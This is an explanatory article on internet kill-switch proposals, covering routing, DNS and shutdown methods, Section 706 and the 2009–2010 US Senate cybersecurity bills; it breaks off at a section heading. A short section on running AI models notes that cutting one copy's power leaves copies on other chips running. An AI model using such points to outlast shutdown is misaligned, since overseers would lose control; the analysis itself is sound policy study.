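# Internet kill-switch proposals: the 2010 debate, the shutdowns that followed, and lessons for switching off AI

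## How the internet is connected and what shutting it down can mean

An internet kill switch would let one authority quickly shut down a country's entire internet or, in the boldest version, the whole world's. The phrase caught on in the United States in 2010, when journalists and critics applied it to a Senate cybersecurity bill whose sponsors denied proposing one. In January 2011 the Egyptian government took most of its country offline, and other governments have since done the same. The idea returned in 2025 and 2026, when researchers and legislators asked how a dangerous artificial intelligence could be shut down.

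Opponents of kill switches have said that nobody could build one, that it would not help in a real emergency, and that no government should hold such a power. A person can accept any one of these claims while rejecting the others. Judging the first takes some knowledge of how the internet is connected.

### From a home computer to a foreign website

When someone in Lisbon opens a web page on a server in São Paulo, the browser has the site's name, such as example.com, but the machines that move data use numerical addresses, such as 192.0.2.1. The Domain Name System, or DNS, turns the name into the address. The browser sends a query to a resolver, a computer usually belonging to the person's internet provider. If the resolver has looked up the name recently, it reuses the answer. Otherwise it works down a hierarchy of servers. A root server gives the location of the servers for .com, one of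 those gives the location of the site's own name server, and that server returns the address.

The root would be a poor place for a kill switch. Twelve organisations run it from thousands of sites, according to the Root Server Operators' *FAQ*. Resolvers can keep the root's answers for up to two days, and typically less than 1% of queries require contacting the root again, so even a total failure would take effect slowly. The operators warn that they may ignore requests to block a country. That is only a policy, and a government could pressure an operator within its reach. To shut down the root, it would have to pressure all twelve, which range from universities to a government agency. They connect through hundreds of different network providers, according to the Root Server Operators' *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026).

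Once the computer in Lisbon has the address, it splits its request into packets, small blocks of data that each carry the sender's and recipient's addresses. The home router sends each packet to the provider, and a series of routers then passes it on. Each router forwards a packet based only on its destination address, as Rekhter, Li and Hares explain in *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (2006), the technical standard for routing between networks. Neither the sender nor any central computer chooses the path.

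The provider's network is an autonomous system, a network that one operator runs under its own routing policy. Large companies and universities have their own too. An automated report of 5 December 2026 on RIPE's *routing-wg*, a mailing list for network operators, listed 79,972 autonomous systems, of which only 11,244 carried traffic for others. The average route was 4.7 networks long, so the packet from Lisbon probably crosses two or three networks that neither the person nor the website deals with.

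Many networks meet at internet exchange points, shared sites where they pass traffic directly to each other. According to the Internet Society's *IXP Tracker*, this is cheaper than sending local traffic abroad and paying to bring it back. Packet Clearing House's *Report on Internet Exchange Point Locations* lists exchange points in 161 countries, including 132 in the United States and 34 in Brazil. It also describes what a country needs at home for its networks to keep working together when the outside cables are down: exchange points, root servers, and the servers for its national domain (.br in Brazil's case). The same equipment would let a government cut the outside links on purpose and keep the domestic internet running.

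Between Portugal and Brazil, the packet travels as light through a fibre-optic cable on the seabed. Undersea cables carry over 99% of intercontinental data traffic, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. *Invisible highways* (Global Issues, 2026) reports 150 to 200 cable incidents a year, and an ITU official told UN News (2026) that laying a new cable often takes years. A well-connected country can shift its traffic to other cables, but ITU found that many countries, particularly small islands, depend on a handful of cable systems.

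Engineers call a place like that a choke point: a site, company or device through which so much traffic passes that whoever controls it controls the whole. A single building can be one. On 7 July 2025 a fire at the Ramses Central telecommunications building in Cairo killed four people, disrupted internet and telephone service in Egypt and stopped trading for a time on the Cairo stock exchange, as APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026) recounts. (APNIC is the body that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.)

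### How routes appear and disappear

Autonomous systems exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP. The routers at the edge of each network announce to their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach, and through which chain of networks. Each router stores the announcements it receives, uses the best path to each block of addresses, and announces that path to its own neighbours.

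Suppose the world had only four networks. Home serves the person in Lisbon, and Shop hosts the website. North and South lie between them, each with one link to Home and one to Shop. Shop announces its addresses to North and South, and both pass the announcement on to Home, so Home's router has two paths to Shop. It uses the one through North, perhaps because North charges less. Then a digger cuts the cable between North and Shop.

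1. The BGP connection over that cable closes, which cancels every route that North and Shop had announced to each other.
2. North's router searches its stored announcements for another path to Shop. It finds none, and sends Home a route withdrawal, a message that North no longer offers a path to those addresses.
3. Home's router drops the path through North, finds the path through South on file, and starts using it.
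4. Home's router announces the new path. If Home is willing to carry North's traffic, North can reach Shop again as well, by way of Home and South.

Nobody gave an order, and the person in Lisbon may notice only a pause. This is what people mean when they say that the internet routes around damage.

Suppose the cable is repaired, but Shop then withdraws its own addresses, by mistake or because a government demanded it. North and South both lose their direct route to Shop and have no other, so both send withdrawals to Home. Every cable still works, but no router outside Shop has a path to it, so packets for the website can't be delivered. BGP can route around a broken link only if the destination network is still announcing its addresses.

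Facebook took itself offline on 4 October 2021, when a configuration change disrupted its whole internal backbone. In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Martinho and Strickx describe the outage as seen from Cloudflare, which runs a large network and a public DNS resolver. They put the first burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC. Facebook had withdrawn the routes to its own DNS servers, and some ten minutes later Cloudflare's resolver could no longer find facebook.com. Other Facebook addresses still had working routes but were of little use without DNS. People and apps kept retrying, which sent resolvers thirty times the usual number of queries. Facebook.com could be found again at about 21:20. The outage also hampered Facebook's own staff as they tried to end it. Any shutdown switch carries the same risk if it cuts off the people who would have to reverse it.

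An operator can therefore make its own network unreachable in minutes, but it can't do the same to the other eighty thousand or so networks. APNIC stresses that BGP has no single authoritative routing table. Each router builds its own view from its neighbours' announcements, so there is no master copy to erase.

### The levers

A government that wants a shutdown seldom does the technical work itself. It orders telecommunications carriers to do it, and can enforce the order only on those it can compel through law, licensing or threats. Carriers use different methods, each with its own weakness. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), written for the digital rights group Access Now, catalogues these methods.

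Carriers can withdraw routes, or keep the routes and have their routers discard the traffic. During a coup attempt in January 2019, about three quarters of Gabon's internet addresses dropped out of the global routing system in a shutdown that lasted 28 hours. The method works better on a whole country than on one district, because routing protocols can redirect traffic along other routes and changes take time to spread. But users can do almost nothing about it unless they already have separate equipment, such as a satellite link.

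Changing DNS is less drastic and less effective. A carrier's resolver can return a false address for a site, or none, but a user can often get past that by switching to a resolver abroad. The effects can also cross borders. Björksten reports that Chinese networks forge replies to DNS queries, including queries from foreigners whose traffic happens to pass through China.

Filtering devices sit in the path of traffic and block it according to the addresses and other labels it carries. A more intrusive kind, deep packet inspection, reassembles the packets and examines their contents. A virtual private network, which sends encrypted traffic through a computer elsewhere, will usually get past a simple filter unless the filter blocks the private network too. Carriers can also slow a service until nobody can use it. The Internet Society gives the example of moving phones from 4G to 2G, which runs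 well under one megabit per second, and notes that outsiders struggle to tell this from ordinary congestion.

The crudest way to shut down the internet is to cut the power or the cable. In May 2019, while Malawi was transmitting its election results, somebody took an axe to fibre-optic lines, according to news reports that Björksten cites. Early in the Syrian uprising, the authorities often shut off electricity in districts where protesters planned to gather. Cutting the power works immediately, and the authorities can deny doing it on purpose because outages happen anyway, but it also turns off street lights and heating.

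### Five things people call a kill switch

Arguments about kill switches go wrong most often because the two sides have different targets in mind. There are at least five possible targets, and proving that one cannot be shut down may not show that the others can't be.

None of the levers above can stop the global internet on its own. Someone would have to get tens of thousands of operators, under nearly every government, to withdraw their routes at about the same time, or wreck many cables, exchange points and power supplies. Björksten observes that governments have very rarely interfered with even the shared core, probably because so many countries rely on it and run it together.

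A government can **cut a country's outside links** by ordering the companies that run the international gateways, where traffic enters and leaves, to withdraw routes or discard packets. How hard this is depends mainly on how many links there are and how many companies own them. Domestic sites may keep working if the country has exchange points and DNS servers within its borders.

Carriers can cut users off by switching off mobile data or home broadband, which blocks domestic sites as well as foreign ones. The area affected can be as small as a railway, as when San Francisco's BART system shut down communications on its trains in 2011. In Borneo in 2013, people reported that the authorities had powered down the mobile towers around key polling stations. Satellite services make this method less effective because a subscriber with a dish does not need the local carrier.

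**Isolating particular systems.** If a power grid's control computers are connected to the internet, the utility can unplug them or block all but essential traffic. The 2010 Senate bill dealt with listed systems of this sort. This is the most modest of the five, since everyone else stays online, and technically it needs only the cooperation of the system's owner. But the system may not be able to run alone, because it may rely on remote staff, suppliers and data feeds that the disconnection would cut off. Disconnecting it after the attackers have done their damage also restores nothing. Communications networks depend on the power grid in turn, and they went down with the electricity when the Russia-linked hacking group Sandworm caused power cuts in Ukraine in the winters of 2015 and 2016.

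**Blocking one service.** Governments usually block individual messaging apps and social networks with DNS changes and filters. Users tend to switch to other services. When Brazil blocked WhatsApp in 2016, large numbers moved to Viber and similar apps. Routing changes can also block a service, but with more risk of cutting off people the block wasn't meant for. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing false routes to it. The routes spread through the company's upstream providers and across the internet, making YouTube unreachable worldwide for hours.

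The Oxford Internet Institute sorts the deliberate disruptions its researchers have identified into four types: blackouts, network shutdowns, blocked platforms and slowdowns. The list does not include halting the global internet or isolating a power grid, so the record of real shutdowns is much weaker evidence about those two measures than about cutting off countries, users and services, for which it is good evidence.

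### What running an AI model takes

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Running the model to produce answers or actions, called inference, requires a copy of the weights and enough computer chips to hold them and do the arithmetic. A small model can run on a laptop, while the largest need racks of specialised chips in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling. The network connection lets users reach the model and lets the model act on other computers. The chips can keep computing after that connection is cut. Cutting their power stops that copy of the model, but a second copy running on other chips, in another building or country, continues.

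## The 1934 wartime power and the 2009 cybersecurity bill

The United States has had a way to compel carriers to disconnect people since before the internet existed. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the country's main communications law, is still in force and lets the President close or take over communications facilities in war or under threat of war. In 2009 a group of senators proposed a further power over internet traffic in particular, but Congress never passed their bill.

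### What Section 706 allows

David Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, traces the wartime power over communications to the Radio Act of 1912, which President Woodrow Wilson used in the First World War to put every radio station in the country under the Navy. To take over telephones and telegraphs, Wilson needed a separate resolution of Congress, which he obtained in July 1918. He handed both systems to the Postmaster General and left the companies' managers to run them much as before. That authority ended with the war, and the 1934 Act at first let the President close or seize only radio stations.

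Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, in *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), recommended extending the President's power over radio to wire communications, which it took to include cables. Messages often travelled partly by radio and partly by wire, so the committee thought controlling one without the other would be ineffective. The President also could not stop in an emergency to negotiate with several thousand independent telephone companies and the firms in other businesses that owned thousands of miles of line. Congress extended the power in January 1942.

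The section, codified as 47 U.S.C. § 606, therefore has different triggers for radio and wire. The President can close a radio station after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or some "other national emergency", but can close a wire facility only after proclaiming a war or threat of war involving the United States. In either case, the President must also consider the step necessary for national security or defence. The wire power, unlike the radio power, expires six months after the war or threat ends. Congress can end the wire power sooner by a resolution that does not need the President's approval.

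After the proclamation, the President can suspend the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates communications. The President can also close a facility and have its equipment removed, or let a government department use it. The owner must be compensated for use or control, but the section provides no compensation for closure. A person who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in prison. The maximum fine for a company is $5,000, a small amount for a large carrier. Penalties are much higher for anyone who meant to injure the United States.

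In *Executive Order 9089* (1942), Franklin Roosevelt delegated the wartime power over wire communications to the Defense Communications Board, a group of military and civilian officials. The Board could choose particular lines, or whole classes of them, for the armed forces to use, inspect or close. Roosevelt told it to do so only where the war effort required it, and to spare industry and civilian morale as far as possible. This contradicts JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), in which Frederick Joyce, a telecommunications lawyer, writes that no President has ever invoked these powers. The order names no particular lines, so it shows that Roosevelt delegated the power but not that anybody closed a line under it.

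President Truman revoked that order in 1947, but the statute remained. A later order delegates most of the authority under the section to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who can act once the President makes the required proclamation. Joyce's more serious complaint is that the Act does not define "war" or "national emergency", so the President decides when they exist.

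### Whether an internet provider counts

Section 706 does not mention the internet, so the President's power to close an internet provider's network depends on whether the network counts as a "facility or station for wire communication".

The Act's definitions favour a broad reading. The FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934) defines wire communication as sending signals of all kinds by wire, cable or a similar connection, together with the equipment and services for "the receipt, forwarding, and delivery of communications". A router that passes packets down a fibre-optic cable fits this definition. The owner need not be a telephone company, since the House committee also had private firms' lines in mind. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, counts internet networks as wire facilities in Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*. The Senate's homeland security committee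 took a similar view in 2010, reporting in a passage quoted by Opderbeck that the President could take over wire communications and "shut a network down". The sponsors of that year's Senate bill used this reading to defend the bill.

The main doubt, which Opderbeck raises, is whether the President's emergency power over the internet depends on the FCC's ordinary power over it. The FCC's power has been in dispute for years. In 2015 the agency classed broadband providers as common carriers, companies that must serve the public on regulated terms, and in 2018 it reversed itself, as a federal appeals court recounted in *Wireless Internet Serv. Providers Ass'n v. FCC*. Campaigners for network neutrality, the rule that providers must not interfere with the content they carry, wanted the FCC to claim wide authority over the internet. Opderbeck noted the irony that, if the President's power does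 depend on the FCC's, they may have been giving the President a kill switch.

This objection has some force against two parts of Section 706. The President's wartime power to give certain messages priority applies only to a "carrier subject to this chapter", and the President can't suspend FCC rules for internet providers if the FCC has made none. But the clause on closing wire facilities mentions neither carriers nor rules. A court that wanted to read that clause narrowly would do better to cite the 1941 committee, which expected the President to act "in particular instances" and denied that any agency planned to run communications systems in general. That history fits a power to close one cable better than a power to close every provider in the country.

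Jessica Rosenworcel, a former head of the FCC, noted in Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet* that the government had not applied Section 706 directly to the internet. She added that a President who wanted to would need only a favourable opinion from the Attorney General.

The wording seems to favor the broad reading for a provider's cables and routers, but supports it much less for the computers at either end. The 2010 committee doubted that the section would let the President make an electricity company protect its own network, or order carriers to block one kind of malicious traffic. The President may therefore have the power to close a network but not to order the smaller step that would deal with the attack.

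The law makes mobile networks easier to shut down because they use radio. A President who judged it necessary for national security could close them after proclaiming a disaster, even one unrelated to war. In 1934 this looser condition mattered mainly to broadcasters and ships, but many people now get online by phone.

### The Cybersecurity Act of 2009

Senators Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat, and Olympia Snowe, a Republican, introduced the Cybersecurity Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 773*, 2009) with two colleagues on 1 April 2009. Much of the bill dealt with research grants, scholarships, security standards and the licensing of professionals. The kill-switch argument was about Section 18.

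Paragraph 2 let the President declare a "cybersecurity emergency" and then restrict or stop internet traffic to and from any compromised federal government or critical infrastructure network. Paragraph 3 required the President to put an agency in charge of the response and restoring service. Paragraph 6 let the President order any government or critical infrastructure network disconnected "in the interest of national security". It was broader than paragraph 2 because it required neither a declared emergency nor any sign that the network had been compromised.

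Section 14 would have given the Secretary of Commerce access to all relevant data about these networks, even if other laws restricted that access.

None of this amounted to a switch for the whole internet. Scientific American's *Conspiracy theory* rejected the idea that President Obama could use the bill to stop internet traffic. But the reach of Section 18 depended on which networks counted as critical. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal lists the bill's examples, which included energy, water, banking, shipping and telecommunications. According to Mark (2009), in *Bill Would Grant President Unprecedented Cyber-security Powers*, the President could designate private networks as critical with no other review. If one of them belonged to a large internet provider, an order to stop traffic to and from it would also take the provider's customers offline, possibly millions of them.

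In *The Cybersecurity Act of 2009* (2009), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, doubted that the shutdown power would be of much use even when applied to the systems it was meant for. He deliberately left aside whether a President ought to have the power. He did not believe that anyone could pick out a distinct set of crucial networks. If the government protected only water, power and communications while other networks were under attack, the utilities would still need spare parts from factories and fuel from trucking companies, and their own staff and offices would be relying on commercial internet providers. What counts as essential also changes with time and place. A city can go without water for a day but not for a week, and a hospital needs different records in a disaster than on an ordinary morning.

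Internet companies and civil liberties groups objected to the power itself, and Rockefeller's aides spent months on a revision. The U.S. Senate's *S. 773 Amdt* (2009), a draft of 19 August, removed both the explicit shutdown power and the disconnection paragraph. It still allowed the President to declare an emergency if a compromised system posed an immediate threat to strategic national interests, and then, in coordination with industry, to "direct the national response to the cyber threat".

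That did not satisfy the critics. McCullagh (2009), who obtained the draft for CNET, wrote that it still appeared to let the President take temporary control of private networks. Mark (2009), in *Revised Bill Still Gives Obama Unprecedented Cyber-security Powers*, reported that both versions allowed the President to shut private networks down. The August text doesn't plainly grant that power, but it doesn't rule it out either, because the drafters never said what directing a national response could involve.

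The next version, the Senate Commerce Committee's March 2010 draft of the *Cybersecurity Act of 2010*, set tighter limits on the government. It required the government to choose critical systems by objective criteria, after a formal rule-making process, and let owners appeal. The government could still designate systems temporarily in an emergency. The amended bill also disclaimed any expansion of existing presidential authority, according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. Existing authority included Section 706, so the disclaimer left that older power unchanged.

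According to LegiScan's *US SB773* (2009), the committee reported the amended bill to the full Senate on 17 December 2010, in the last weeks of that Congress, and the bill died there.

### A procedure for cutting off mobile phones

The federal government already had a procedure for smaller shutdowns. After the bombings of London's transport system in July 2005, US authorities feared similar attacks and cut mobile service in four New York road tunnels without notifying the carriers or the public. NSTAC's *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, a review by the committee that advises the President on telecommunications, describes the disorder that followed, at a time when people badly needed to communicate. The committee recommended a single process for any future shutdown, and in March 2006 federal officials approved Standard Operating Procedure 303.

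A state's homeland security adviser, that adviser's deputy, or officials at the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre can decide to cut service. They contact a federal coordinating centre, which asks a set list of questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary. The coordinating centre also confirms to the carriers that the request is genuine, and the carriers then switch off service. A similar process restores it. A shutdown can cover a single tunnel or bridge, or an entire metropolitan area.

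The department describes the process as voluntary, and the published outline does not require a presidential proclamation or a judge's approval. The process is meant for emergencies such as the threat of a radio-triggered bomb. Carriers would also be cutting people off from emergency calls, so the advisory committee wanted someone to ask questions first.

In July 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested the full procedure, including those questions, under the Freedom of Information Act. Interest in such powers had grown since 2011, when BART cut off mobile service at four stations for three hours to disrupt a protest. The department first replied that it could find no relevant records. After EPIC appealed, the department found the procedure but blacked out nearly all of the text, and EPIC sued in February 2013.

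The department argued that publication could endanger lives, because someone who knew how the centre verified a request could impersonate an official and interfere with a shutdown, leaving a bomber free to use the network. In November 2013 a federal judge, James Boasberg, ordered the department to release the document because it had not identified with any precision whose safety was at risk. Courthouse News reported that he acknowledged somebody might misuse the information.

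The D.C. Circuit reversed him in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2015). It held that the law protects "any individual", including people near a bomb whom nobody can name in advance. The department could therefore keep much, and perhaps all, of the procedure secret. The court sent the case back so that a judge could check for passages that were safe to publish, and the department released some further text in July 2015. The Supreme Court declined in January 2016 to hear EPIC's appeal.

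The department's fear of impersonators applies to kill switches generally. If officials can operate a switch quickly over the phone, an attacker may also try to operate it, or to block it. Secrecy gives some protection, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions would stop an unnecessary shutdown.

### The attempt at repeal

In September 2020 members of both parties introduced bills to remove the President's power to close communications facilities. Rand Paul, a Republican, and Ron Wyden and Gary Peters, both Democrats, sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020* (2020). Tulsi Gabbard, then a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House. Paul argued that no President of either party should be able to shut down or take over the internet alone, according to Reason's *Rand Paul, Tulsi Gabbard, Thomas Massie,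 Ron Wyden Join Forces* (2020). In 2026 he also objected to a government power to shut down AI.

Their bill, only a few lines long, would have struck out the radio and wire powers and the related provisions on compensation and limits. The President would have kept the wartime power to give certain messages priority and the power to use troops against anyone obstructing communications.

Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, preferred to restrict the power. Her office's paper *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* accepted that nobody can shut down the internet itself, but warned that a President could order American providers to stop operating. It also said that a President might one day need such authority. Her bill would have allowed an order only against an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, and only if no less restrictive measure would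 work. The President would have had to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours. The order would have lapsed 48 hours after that notice unless three-fifths of each chamber approved it, including at least a quarter of the minority party's members. Congressional leaders could have agreed to extend that deadline. The government would have had to compensate both providers and their customers.

Eshoo's version would have kept a kill switch for real emergencies but made it hard for a President to prolong a shutdown. A two-day blackout could still do a great deal of harm, and members of Congress would have to organise a vote during it.

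Congress enacted neither approach, and the two repeal bills died in committee. Matthew Conaty told the broadcaster GBH that he knew of nobody else pressing for reform (*How a century old law could be used to assert presidential*, 2025). In April 2026, the U.S. Code's *War powers of President* still contained all eight subsections of Section 706, including the powers over radio and wire.

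## The 2010 Senate bill and how it ended

Joseph Lieberman, an independent who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, S. 3480, on 10 June 2010. His co-sponsors were Susan Collins, the committee's senior Republican, and Tom Carper, a Democrat. Six days later, Harman (2010) introduced a companion bill in the House with Peter King. The kill-switch label predated the bill. CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010) noted that the idea had appeared in the 2009 drafts and that Rockefeller had praised the new bill.

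Most of the bill was unrelated to shutdowns. It would have created a cyberspace office in the White House and a National Center for Cybersecurity and Communications in the Department of Homeland Security. It would also have rewritten the security rules for federal agencies and made it easier to hire specialists.

One provision explicitly let the new center's director disconnect a federal agency's network from the rest of the government's systems if the network badly failed a security test and the agency did not fix the problems. The critics discussed below were worried about what the government could do to networks it did not own, and none of them objected to this provision.

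### Which systems the emergency power covered

The emergency power applied only to "covered critical infrastructure", systems on a Homeland Security list whose disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe. According to *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report on the bill, the department's working test for a catastrophe was some combination of more than 2,500 prompt deaths, more than $25 billion of economic damage in the first year, mass evacuations lasting over a month, and severe harm to national security.

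The list would name particular systems rather than whole companies. It could include the computers that control a large dam or vital parts of a telecommunications network. As with the 2009 bill, the controversy was over the telecommunications equipment, because it also carries the public's traffic.

The Congressional Budget Office and the committee disagreed about how long the list would be. The Office, which estimates what bills will cost, thought the bill's security rules could apply to more than 50,000 public bodies, including police departments, hospitals and water systems. The committee did not believe that 50,000 entities could meet such a high threshold. The department's criteria support the committee's view, since very few hospitals or police departments have a computer system whose failure would kill 2,500 people. But the department had based those criteria on its own interpretation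 of "catastrophe". The committee expected it to keep a similar standard, though a later Secretary could have chosen a looser one.

The sponsors also said that nobody could use the list for censorship, because the bill barred the Secretary from listing a system "based solely on" activities that the First Amendment protects. The word "solely" weakens that assurance, because the rule would have allowed the Secretary to list such a system if there was a second reason for doing so.

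### From declaration to order

Section 249 of the U.S. Senate's *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* sets out the emergency procedure. Suppose an attacker has broken into the control software of several large electricity companies and is about to cut the power. Under the version the committee approved, the following would happen.

1. The President declares a national cyber emergency and names the systems it covers. There must be an ongoing or imminent attempt to exploit a weakness in a way that disrupts those systems or seriously threatens to. The attacker can be "any individual or entity", so a criminal gang is enough.
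2. The President tells Congress what the threat is, why the ordinary security rules can't deal with it, and what measures are necessary. This report comes before any order if possible. If not, it follows as soon as possible, with an explanation for the delay.
3. The center's director orders the companies to carry out response plans that they have prepared in advance, and develops any further measures. The director must make sure that these are the "least disruptive means feasible".
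4. The companies comply immediately. A company can propose a different measure, but it must obey the original order until the director agrees that the alternative would work at least as well. A company that disobeys faces a civil penalty, whose size the bill left open.
5. The measures lapse after 30 days unless the director explains in writing why they are still necessary and the President reaffirms them in writing. The President can keep renewing them for 30 days at a time, up to a total that the sponsors put at 120 days. Going further takes a joint resolution of Congress, which can add up to 120 more.

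In this example, the least-disruptive rule would favour blocking outside connections to the companies' control computers over telling internet providers to cut off a region. But the director both chose the measures and judged whether they met the rule, and the section did not assign anyone else to check.

The time limit was a stronger safeguard. Under Section 706, Congress has to act to end the President's wartime power early, whereas the measures under S. 3480 would end unless Congress voted to extend them. The bill also kept a small group of members from blocking that vote, because a resolution to extend the measures would skip the committees, allow no amendments and get at most ten hours of debate in the Senate. This section of the bill did not say whether a President who ran out of time could declare a new emergency over the same threat.

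Companies that obeyed would have faced little legal liability. In lawsuits over the incident, they would have owed no punitive damages, and damages for pain and suffering only to people who had been physically hurt. Nobody could have sued a company over the direct results of an ordered measure it had carried out in good faith, except for death, serious injury or substantial damage to a person's main home. In those excepted cases, the government would have defended the company and paid.

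The budget office expected such claims to cost about $10 million between 2016 and 2020. It thought it very unlikely, though possible, that a response plan would interrupt telephone or electricity service. The protection was fair to companies acting under orders, but it also removed much of their financial reason to question an order that would cut off their own customers.

### What the June substitute changed

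The sponsors replaced their text on 24 June, the day of the committee vote. They had taken suggestions from other senators, hearing witnesses, companies and civil liberties groups. The main changes to the emergency power and the list were these:

| | Bill of 10 June | Substitute of 24 June |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a declaration | Not stated in the emergency section | An ongoing or imminent attempt to exploit a cyber risk |
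| Length of measures | 30 days, renewable by the President without limit | Congress must approve any extension beyond 120 days |
| "Least disruptive" to whom | The covered systems | The covered systems and the country's wider network |
| Other people's traffic | No specific protection | No restrictions unless the director finds that nothing else will work |
| Government control of private systems | No express ban | Banned |
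| Owners' alternative measures | Less protection from lawsuits than for ordered measures | The same protection, if at least as effective |
| Challenge to being listed | No set process | Appeal within the department |

In a speech on 10 June, recorded in *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, Lieberman (2010) told the Senate that the bill did not permit the government to "take over" private networks. Section 249 did not rule out a takeover until two weeks later, when the ban on taking control brought the text into line with the sponsors' promise.

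The rule on other people's traffic is the most relevant to the charge that the bill created a kill switch. Under the substitute, the director could order a carrier to block packets going to or from the equipment under attack. The director could restrict traffic that was merely passing through only after finding that no other measure would keep the covered system or the national network running. This was a real limit, but it also confirmed that the bill let the government cut off ordinary users as a last resort, which the sponsors' public statements had not made clear.

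### The sponsors' defence

Lieberman answered the critics at the committee vote, in a statement included in the committee's *S. 3480, The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*. He said that if a kill switch was "even technologically feasible", the President already had one, because Section 706 arguably allowed the President to shut down much of the country's communications in an actual or impending attack. His bill would let a President act on individual systems without having to close whole networks. He didn't explain why he doubted that a kill switch was feasible, but his argument didn't depend on that doubt, since the bill couldn't create an unfeasible switch and the older law already allowed a feasible one.

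The committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), a fact sheet from the day before, made the same case at greater length. It described the President's power under Section 706 as "nearly unchecked" and noted that the President could use it without first telling Congress. The sponsors argued that their bill would make a President far less likely to use that power.

They also had evidence that officials did not know what the law allowed. In February 2010 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, staged a simulated cyberattack on the United States called Cyber ShockWave. Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general, played the Attorney General. According to the committee's report, Gorelick said several times that the law was unsettled on what the President could tell private companies to do, even to prevent mass casualties. At a hearing on 15 June, Philip Reitinger of the Department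 of Homeland Security testified that the government believed it might have the authority under Section 706 and other laws he did not specify.

The comparison with Section 706 was fair about the reach of the two powers, since closing a carrier's whole network is more drastic than ordering it to block one kind of malicious traffic. But the President can close wire facilities under Section 706 only in a war or under threat of war, while S. 3480 required only a serious cyberattack. The bill would therefore have given the President a narrower power that was easier to invoke, without repealing the broader one. The sponsors may have been right that a President with the narrower power would not use the broader one, but they could have made sure of it by restricting Section 706 in the same bill.

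Lieberman made the sponsors' case harder four days before the vote. In CNN's *Interviews With Senators Lieberman, Murkowski, Feinstein and Lugar* (2010), he called the fears about free speech "total misinformation" and said the government should never take over the internet. But in the same answer, he gave the example of a President telling an internet provider to disconnect the American internet from all traffic from a foreign country. He then said that China's government could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that "we need to have that here, too."

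His example was much closer to a kill switch than anything in the fact sheet. Most traffic from a foreign country is not addressed to a power station or a bank's core systems, so under the substitute the director could have blocked all of that country's traffic only after finding that nothing else would work. Lieberman was plainly talking about wartime defence, not censorship, but citing China was a poor way to reassure people who feared censorship. The next day the OpenNet Initiative's *Lieberman Dismisses Concerns Over Internet Bill* (2010) listed bloggers, privacy advocates and technology executives among those attacking the bill.

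### The objections and the replies

The Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for an open internet, wrote to the bill's sponsors on the day of the vote. CDT (2010) praised their willingness to make changes and welcomed the new limits on emergencies and the fact that the bill did not put the military or the National Security Agency in charge of civilian networks. Its main concern was that the bill did not specify what the director could order companies to do, and it asked the sponsors to list the actions they had in mind.

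The committee's report later gave two examples, blocking a particular malicious signature and directing an electricity company to protect its network, but nothing in the bill confined the director to orders of that kind. The sponsors relied instead on the general limits, with some reason, because a fixed list of permitted actions might have left out one needed against a new kind of attack. A list of forbidden actions does not have that drawback, and the substitute contained one, but it did not forbid cutting off the public. CDT noticed this too, writing that the clause on passing traffic "implies some authority to shut down or limit Internet traffic", but still preferred to have the clause.

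Both CDT and Free Press, a group that campaigns on media and internet policy, objected to the lack of judicial review. An owner who disputed a system's place on the list could appeal within the department but could not challenge the decision in federal court. In a statement on 2 February 2011, as the sponsors prepared to reintroduce the bill, Free Press (2011) also complained that the old version had not expressly ruled out a kill switch, although it had not expressly created one. It further objected that the President only had to notify Congress before acting.

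That last complaint is accurate only for the first 120 days, because the substitute required Congress to approve anything longer. But a communications shutdown would do most of its harm long before then. The least-disruptive rule was supposed to protect the public during that time, but no court or anyone else outside the executive could enforce it, so the public would have had to trust the director to follow it.

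The sponsors had the better of the argument on surveillance. Their fact sheet denied that the bill would let the President monitor private networks, and the bill's text supports them. EPIC's *New Cybersecurity Legislation Introduced* (2010) reported that even the first version did not let emergency measures override the wiretapping and foreign intelligence laws. EPIC did not make the kill-switch charge itself in its notices on the bill. Its *Cybersecurity Legislation Moves Forward in Congress* (2010) attributed the charge to "critics" and recorded that the committee had since added limits. CDT had a narrower worry about a different part of the bill. The government planned to monitor traffic to and from federal agencies at the internet providers, where it might also pick up private messages between other people. CDT asked for an explicit ban on that.

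The bill's everyday security rules gave companies another reason for concern, because they would apply whether or not a President declared an emergency. In a fact sheet, the sponsors responded to claims that the bill would raise costs, hold back innovation and upset international standards for technology products. They replied that the rules covered only the most critical systems and that owners could choose how to meet them. The budget office declined to estimate the cost of the rules because the department had not yet written them. Industry was not united against the bill. At the June hearing Sara Santarelli, Verizon's chief network security officer, supported using the government's buying power to make equipment manufacturers improve security.

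### From the committee vote to the 2011 bill

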